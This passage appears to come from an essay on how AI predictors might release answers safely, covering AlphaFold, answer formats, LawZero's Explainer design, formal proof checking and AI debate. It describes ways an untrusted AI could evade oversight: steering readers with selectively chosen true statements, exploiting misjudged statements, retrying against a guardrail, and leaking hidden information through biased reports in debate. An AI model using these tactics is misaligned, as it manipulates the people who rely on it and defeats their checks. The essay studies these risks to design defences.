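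*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a 2020 blind test, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. The biologist Andrei Lupas told *Nature* that AlphaFold's prediction helped his group solve a structure in half an hour after working on it for a decade. They already had X-ray measurements of the protein but needed a good starting model to interpret them. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures.

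Biologists can use AlphaFold's confidence score to judge which parts of a structure to trust, but not to find out why a part scores badly. A low score may mean that this stretch of the protein has no fixed shape, or that AlphaFold had too little information about it. Biologists need other evidence to tell which. They also have to work out for themselves what the protein does, how it folds into that shape and what it does when another molecule binds to it. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts the structures of many proteins with other molecules bound to them, but it also returns only shapes and scores, with no explanation of the binding.

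A high confidence score doesn't prove that a prediction is correct. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's structures with experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024). Many matched the data closely, but even some parts predicted with very high confidence did not.

The system succeeded under conditions that many sciences lack. Biologists had spent decades collecting the structures it learned from, they could state the question precisely, and they could check an answer in the laboratory. For such questions, they gained a great deal without an explanation.

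### Is prediction enough for understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether accurate prediction counts as scientific understanding. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical structure. Both derive the event from laws and starting conditions, and they differ only in whether it has already happened. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people should judge a theory by its predictions, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. On his view, a predictor with an excellent record gives scientists most of what they want from a theory.

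The standard objection is that a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it. Stephen Toulmin made a historical version of this argument in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961). Babylonian astronomers used arithmetic to forecast events in the sky but had no theory of what caused them, while the Greek philosophers of Ionia had theories but could forecast very little. Toulmin thought the Ionians were doing something essential to science that the Babylonians were not.

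In the philosopher of science Henk de Regt's account, scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what it implies in a new situation without doing the exact calculation. Someone who has to ask a predictor about each new situation lacks that skill, however good the answers are. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that people can gain understanding from a model whose workings they can't follow, if they have independent evidence connecting the model to what they are studying.

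Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation must provide. James Woodward argues that it should tell people what would have happened if things had been different. A predictor can do that one case at a time, for instance by estimating whether the antibiotic would still work if the bacterium lacked a certain protein. But a biologist who could ask any such question would still have to find the pattern that connects the answers, which takes much the same imagination as writing a theory.

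The dispute matters in practice when conditions change. If the antibiotic starts to fail against a new strain, biologists who know which protein it attacks can look for mutations in that protein, while those with only the predictor's record know just that it was right about the old strains. Prediction is enough for many decisions under familiar conditions, but it gives people little help in judging whether conditions have changed.

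### Do short answers make language models less accurate?

Restricting the output might also make the answer worse. Language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a model that must give a number immediately may do worse than one that can reason first. In 2024, Tam and colleagues found that strict formats reduced models' accuracy on reasoning tasks. More recent experiments separate the effect of the format from that of answering without reasoning first.

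Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. They compared free answers with answers in fixed formats such as JSON, which puts text into labelled fields that a program can read. All six models with public weights lost accuracy on average, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost about six percentage points. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and less came from software that blocks any word that would break it. Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average when only asked for the format, although OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when software enforced formats other than JSON.

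The losses mostly disappeared when the models could reason first and format the answer afterwards. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found the same with hard mathematics problems:

| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside the format | Reasoning first, then formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 54% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 42% | 58% |
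| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 37% | 57% |

Fan's figures for Haiku 4.5 need care, because Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model. Fan attributes most of the drop to a limit on answer length, which cut many answers off before the end. His format was also unusually demanding, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and the checking of each step. But even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, lost a little on harder problems, falling from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of seven problems out of 133.

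In the test closest to requiring a bare answer, Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply only by filling in the inputs of a software function. The model wrote almost no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current models, but it shows how much a model can depend on the text it writes before answering.

A fixed list of answers can improve accuracy if the model has already reasoned. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking invalid answers can't lower the chance of the correct one, provided the reasoning stays the same and the correct answer is permitted. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%, the other listed options 20% in total, and unlisted replies 40%. Blocking the unlisted replies raises the correct option to 40 / 60, or 67%. If the correct answer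 isn't on the list, as in the search for a mechanism, its probability falls to zero. In their experiments on eleven open models, enforcing the format matched or beat not enforcing it when the prompt was the same.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a format lowered the performance of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 25 percentage points, but that of Qwen3-8B by only about one. This difference suggests that designers should test their own model with and without enforcement. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models may return a wrong answer in a valid format. This is a particular danger for a predictor, because readers can't tell from a probability alone whether it is wrong.

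The safest reading of these experiments is that requiring a short final answer reduces accuracy only slightly if the model can reason first. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do this in one pass: the model writes freely, and the software enforces the format only once the model reaches the answer. The scaffold can then delete the reasoning and release only the number. Including the reasoning in the next question would give the network a memory again, and showing it to people would mean they were reading free text. The experiments also counted correct answers rather than checking probabilities, so designers would still have to measure how the format affects calibration.

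## Releasing explanations while trusting only the probabilities

A scaffold that releases only a number also discards the reasons a scientist or doctor might want. LawZero addresses this by letting the Explainer write statements freely while the inference network estimates how likely each one is to be true.

### How a rated explanation produces a number

The network can answer a question in one pass, or the Explainer can first propose a few relevant statements. Bengio and colleagues compare the first method to quick intuition and the second to slow, deliberate reasoning. In their example, a network given only a mathematical conjecture may be uncertain about it, but a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence.

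Suppose a regulator asks whether a new drug causes serious liver injury in more than one in 1,000 people who take it for a year. The Explainer proposes two statements:

- The liver turns the drug into a toxic by-product.
- The by-product builds up in the body at the normal dose.

The network gives the by-product a 30% chance of forming and, if it forms, a 40% chance of building up. It then estimates how likely a "yes" to the regulator's question is in each case.

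| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of "yes" in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The by-product forms and builds up | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| It forms but doesn't build up | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| It doesn't form | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.104 |

The answer is 10.4%. In symbols,

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z),

where z runs over the possible combinations of true and false statements.

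Thirty statements would have more than a billion combinations, so the system samples combinations instead of adding up all of them. For each sample, it draws "true" or "false" for every statement with the probability the network gives and records the resulting estimate for y, then it averages the estimates from many samples. With 100 samples in the drug example, the average would typically be off by about two percentage points.

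The system can release the list of statements, called the explanation trace, together with the probability. The regulator would see that the 10% comes mainly from the chance that a toxic by-product builds up.

Some of the Explainer's statements are required. For example, if a question involves a press release in which the manufacturer claims that the drug is safe, the Explainer must include "the drug is safe" among its statements. The network then has to estimate whether the claim is true as well as whether a manufacturer would make it.

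### Why LawZero doesn't require a neutral Explainer

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the network that evaluates them is neutral. They compare the arrangement to proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover, and to a court that weighs charges brought by the police.

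The formula above supports this argument mathematically. If the network's probabilities are consistent with one another, the sum equals the network's direct answer whatever statements the Explainer proposes. An Explainer biased towards approval could leave out the by-product and write about the colour of the tablets instead, and the answer would still be 10.4%.

But explanations would not change a perfectly consistent network's answer, since the sum would always equal its direct answer, right or wrong. Explanations can improve the answer only when the network's probabilities are slightly inconsistent, and then the choice of statements can also make the answer worse.

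LawZero's training penalises such mismatches. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines how far frontier language models are from consistency without that training. It tests whether they give the same probability directly as they do by averaging over an unstated cause that they must infer from evidence. There is reason to doubt that they do, because earlier work found that language models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

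### Many attempts at one misjudged statement

In the drug example, if the network wrongly gives the by-product only a 5% chance of building up, the estimate falls from 10.4% to about 5.2%. A regulator who orders extra tests when the estimate is above 10% would then not order them.

An Explainer that can propose many statements has many chances to find such an error. If the network badly misjudges one statement in 100, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 63% among 100 statements and 95% among 300. The m × p bound limits how many answers the predictor can choose among, but not how many statements the Explainer can try.

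The Explainer might learn to find these errors without any hidden goal. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the network's estimate. A statement that the network confidently misjudges can reduce that uncertainty as much as a correct one, so this training could favour the misjudged statement.

Averaging over several explanations helps if most of them avoid the error. If one explanation in ten includes the misjudged statement, the drug estimate falls only to 9.9%, but if all ten include it, averaging doesn't help. The designers can take explanations from several separately trained Explainers, fix the number of explanations before the question arrives, and withhold the answer when the estimates differ widely. Separately trained Explainers could still share a bias if they learned from the same data.

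### Steering with true statements

An Explainer can also influence the reader without changing the number. Suppose all of these statements are true, and the network rates each at 95% or more:

- None of the 900 patients in the main trial suffered a liver injury.
- The trial excluded heavy drinkers.
- The maker of a closely related drug withdrew it because of liver damage.
- Doctors in another country have prescribed the drug for two years.

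An Explainer that shows only the first and last statements makes the drug look safe. But with no injuries among 900 patients, the risk could still be as high as one in 300, more than three times the regulator's limit. The network's ratings don't protect the regulator here, because every statement the regulator reads is true.

The choice of statements also carries information. If 20 true statements bear on the question and the Explainer shows three, it has 1,140 possible selections, or about 10 bits. That is more than a whole-number percentage carries, even before the Explainer chooses any wording. The experiments on persuasion suggest that much of the effect on readers comes from factual claims, so these bits may matter more than the same number of bits in extra digits of the probability.

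*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that argue before a judge. In its example, a system that has to establish that a bridge is unsafe can do so with accurate evidence that also leads the judge to blame neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

Ordinary code can make part of the selection instead. For each statement, the scaffold compares the network's answer if the statement is true with its answer if the statement is false, and shows the statements with the largest differences. In the drug example, the chance of a "yes" is 60% if the by-product builds up and 3.6% if it doesn't, a difference of 56 points. The difference for whether the by-product forms at all is 28 points, so the scaffold would list build-up first even if the Explainer put it last.

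This rule can't show a statement that the Explainer never proposed. The 2025 plan would have the system consider every theory that human scientists have put forward, so that it doesn't overlook one. Readers should also be able to add their own statements and ask the network to rate them.

### What LawZero's safeguards cover

Training for consistency is one safeguard. Bengio and colleagues argue that if a plausible-looking rationale doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities of its statements must conflict somewhere, and training penalises the conflict. This is a good defence against bad reasoning, but it doesn't prevent the one-sided selection described above, because true statements don't conflict with one another.

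The 2025 plan also scores an explanation by the probability that all its statements are true. Adding a statement can never raise that probability, so the score favours short explanations, which leave more out.

The guardrail on release is another safeguard, but its formal rule covers only the effect of releasing the number, not the trace. Designers could extend the rule to cover both together, but the network would then have to predict how people will react to a passage it has never seen, which is much harder than predicting their reaction to one of 101 percentages.

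The scaffold also shouldn't let the Explainer keep rewriting a trace after each refusal. If the guardrail passes one harmful trace in 1,000, an Explainer that submits 700 different harmful traces has about an even chance of getting one through. Limiting it to three attempts would keep that chance at 0.3%.

LawZero's remaining safeguard is that people can see the reasoning. Fornasiere and colleagues expect goals to be harder to hide when the system has to state its causal reasoning. The 2025 plan would also let users ask for more detail about any step. For example, the regulator could ask why the by-product has a 40% chance of building up and get further rated statements about how fast the kidneys remove it.

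Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and such beliefs would not appear in any trace. Visible reasoning also helps some readers more than others. An auditor who compares ten traces for the same question can notice that they all omit the withdrawn drug, while a regulator who reads one trace to make a decision probably can't.

LawZero's argument therefore holds for the probability, to the extent that the network is consistent, but not for the text that people read. Anyone who releases traces still has to restrict what the Explainer can show or ensure that someone tests the statements.

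### Releasing only what a program can check

Readers don't need to trust whoever wrote a formal proof, because a program can check every step. Each step is written in a precise language and must follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, writing these proofs is often harder than doing even very rigorous mathematics on paper, so people have used them largely for critical software and hardware, where mistakes are expensive. A capable predictor could write these proofs instead.

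The proof might be a million characters long, but if only the checker reads it, people learn just one bit, whether the proof was accepted or rejected. Unlike the "yes" about the reactor, "accepted" can't be false as long as the checker works. A hospital could ask for a proof that its dosing program never prescribes more than 40 milligrams a day, and nobody would have to read the proof or trust the system that wrote it.

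The proof covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what people meant. Suppose the hospital wants doses of at most half a milligram per kilogram of body weight. A program that always prescribes zero milligrams meets this requirement. If the formal statement refers only to a number called "weight" and nurses enter pounds, the proof remains valid, but patients get up to 2.2 times the intended limit. If two of the statement's assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, so the proof is worthless.

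People should therefore write the formal statement themselves, or review it line by line. Ten lines of statement are much easier to review than 100,000 lines of proof. If the predictor writes the statement and people accept it unread, the predictor determines what "safe" means.

The checker also needs protection. Some proof systems run small programs contained in the proof while they process it, so a malicious proof could attack the computer. It is safer to use a small, separate checker on an isolated machine and have it read the finished steps without running any programs in the proof. The checker should also list the axioms that the proof uses, because a proof that assumes its own conclusion would otherwise pass.

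People learn little about a claim when the predictor gives no proof of it. The claim may be false, it may be true but too hard to prove, or the predictor may have withheld the proof. People can reduce this uncertainty by also asking for a proof of the opposite claim, though sometimes they will get neither.

Formal proof can't settle most questions about the world, because no axioms describe things like a human liver accurately enough. Proofs can still support a probability. LawZero's design records proven statements as facts, alongside direct measurements, so the network doesn't have to judge whether they are true.

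### Two arguments and a judge

When no program can check a claim, another AI might be able to find the flaws in it. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides who is right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the intuition that each debater can point to a flaw in one part of the other's argument, then to a flaw in the defence of that part, until the disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle.

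Holland and colleagues analyse a precise version of this. One system claims that a long computation, which may depend on human judgements along the way, will probably end in "yes". At each step it reports the probability that the next binary digit is 1, and its opponent either accepts the report or challenges it. After a challenge, the judge repeatedly samples that step alone and rules for whichever system was right about it. If the claim is true, the first system can win at least two-thirds of the time by being honest, whatever its opponent does. The number of samples the judge needs for a challenge doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

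A dishonest debater might still hide one false step among thousands, where even an honest opponent can't find it. Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design, addresses this by having one system break a claim into smaller claims while the other gives each a probability. According to Holland and colleagues' summary, an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. This requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps.

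The design closely resembles the Explainer and the network. The main difference is that a debater is rewarded for winning, while LawZero wants a network with no stake in the outcome.

Holland and colleagues also prove that a debater can win and steer at the same time. It shifts each reported probability slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact, and the judge's record of the debate gradually reveals that fact. The information revealed grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. The leak is fastest when errors in single steps affect the final answer least, because a debater can then shift each report by up to 1/2,400 and still win almost as often as an honest one. Even so, revealing one hidden fact would take roughly six million steps. A trace of five statements leaks almost nothing this way, so the choice of statements is the greater danger for short explanations.

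As a partial remedy, the opponent may also challenge a run of reports that lean consistently in one direction. Longer runs catch smaller shifts, and 256 steps are enough to catch a shift of 1/2,400. With runs of 10,000 steps, a debater would need about 40 times as many steps to reveal the same fact, but the judge would have to do more work.

The experimental evidence for debate is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards (p ≈ 0.03). Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence of a real improvement. As the title indicates, weaker AI models didn't correct their judgements, which is a problem for plans to replace human judges with AI models to save time. Judges who were highly confident after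 the debate were more often right, so a system could act only on confident verdicts.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games for overseeing a stronger system, including debate and a search for hidden back doors in code. For a given gap in skill, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the stronger system improved.

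People who see only the verdict of a debate receive one bit, but the judge reads everything both sides write. The judge therefore needs the most protection from manipulation and shouldn't be the person who acts on the verdict. Training on the verdicts is also a problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses them to decide which answers earn a reward, so a predictor trained that way is rewarded for convincing the judge. LawZero's consequence-invariant training excludes such rewards.

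### Choosing what to release

The choice among these formats depends on the stakes, on whether anyone can verify the claim, and on whether the reader needs reasons.

1. Write down the worst result of a wrong answer. If it is serious and hard to reverse, let the predictor's answer add precautions but never remove any.
2. If a program can check the whole claim, have people write the formal statement and release only the checker's result.
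3. Otherwise, ask whether the reader needs reasons in order to act. A program that blocks another AI's actions above a threshold doesn't, so it should get only the number.
4. If the reader needs reasons, and people can test the most important statements before acting, release the number with a rated trace. Limit the number of statements, have the scaffold rank them by a fixed rule, and cap the Explainer's attempts. If the stakes are high, have a second Explainer propose statements for the opposite answer.
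5. If nobody can test those statements in time, give the reader only the number and keep the trace for auditors.
6. Release free text only when a bad answer would waste little more than time, as with ideas for experiments that a chemist will review and test anyway. If the predictor may already have goals, don't release free text at all.

| Format | Stakes | Who verifies the claim | Does the reader need reasons? |
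|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | Low, or high if the number can only add precautions | Nobody until the outcome is known | No |
| Number with a rated trace | Moderate or high | People, by testing the main statements | Yes |
| Checked proof | Any | A program | No |
| Free text | Low | People, by trying it out | Yes |

### The liver question

Suppose 200,000 people would take the drug each year. At a risk of one in 1,000, it would seriously injure 200 of them, and some would not recover. The regulator therefore decides beforehand that the predictor's answer can lead to extra tests or warnings, but can't replace the usual follow-up of patients. To confirm that the risk is below one in 1,000, that follow-up must find no serious liver injury among about 3,000 patients.

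No program can check the claim, because it is about human bodies. The regulator also needs reasons, because it can't tell from "10%" which patients to monitor or what to measure. Both statements in the trace can be tested. Liver cells in a dish would show whether the by-product forms, and blood samples from a few dozen volunteers would show whether it builds up. The procedure therefore leads to a number with a rated trace.

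The second Explainer, which has to propose statements for the opposite answer, adds that heavy drinkers may clear the by-product more slowly. The main trial excluded heavy drinkers, so the regulator includes some among the volunteers.

Once the results arrive, the regulator no longer relies on the network's estimates of 30% and 40%. The network's estimate of the chance that the drug exceeds the limit is 2% if the by-product doesn't form, 10% if it forms but doesn't build up, and 60% if it builds up. The regulator still relies on these three estimates, but a biased Explainer can no longer affect the answer by choosing a statement about the by-product that the network misjudges.

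If the network wrongly returns 2%, the follow-up still takes place, so patients are no worse off than if nobody had asked it. If it wrongly returns 60%, the regulator might delay a useful drug until the follow-up is complete, and people who need the drug would go without it until then.
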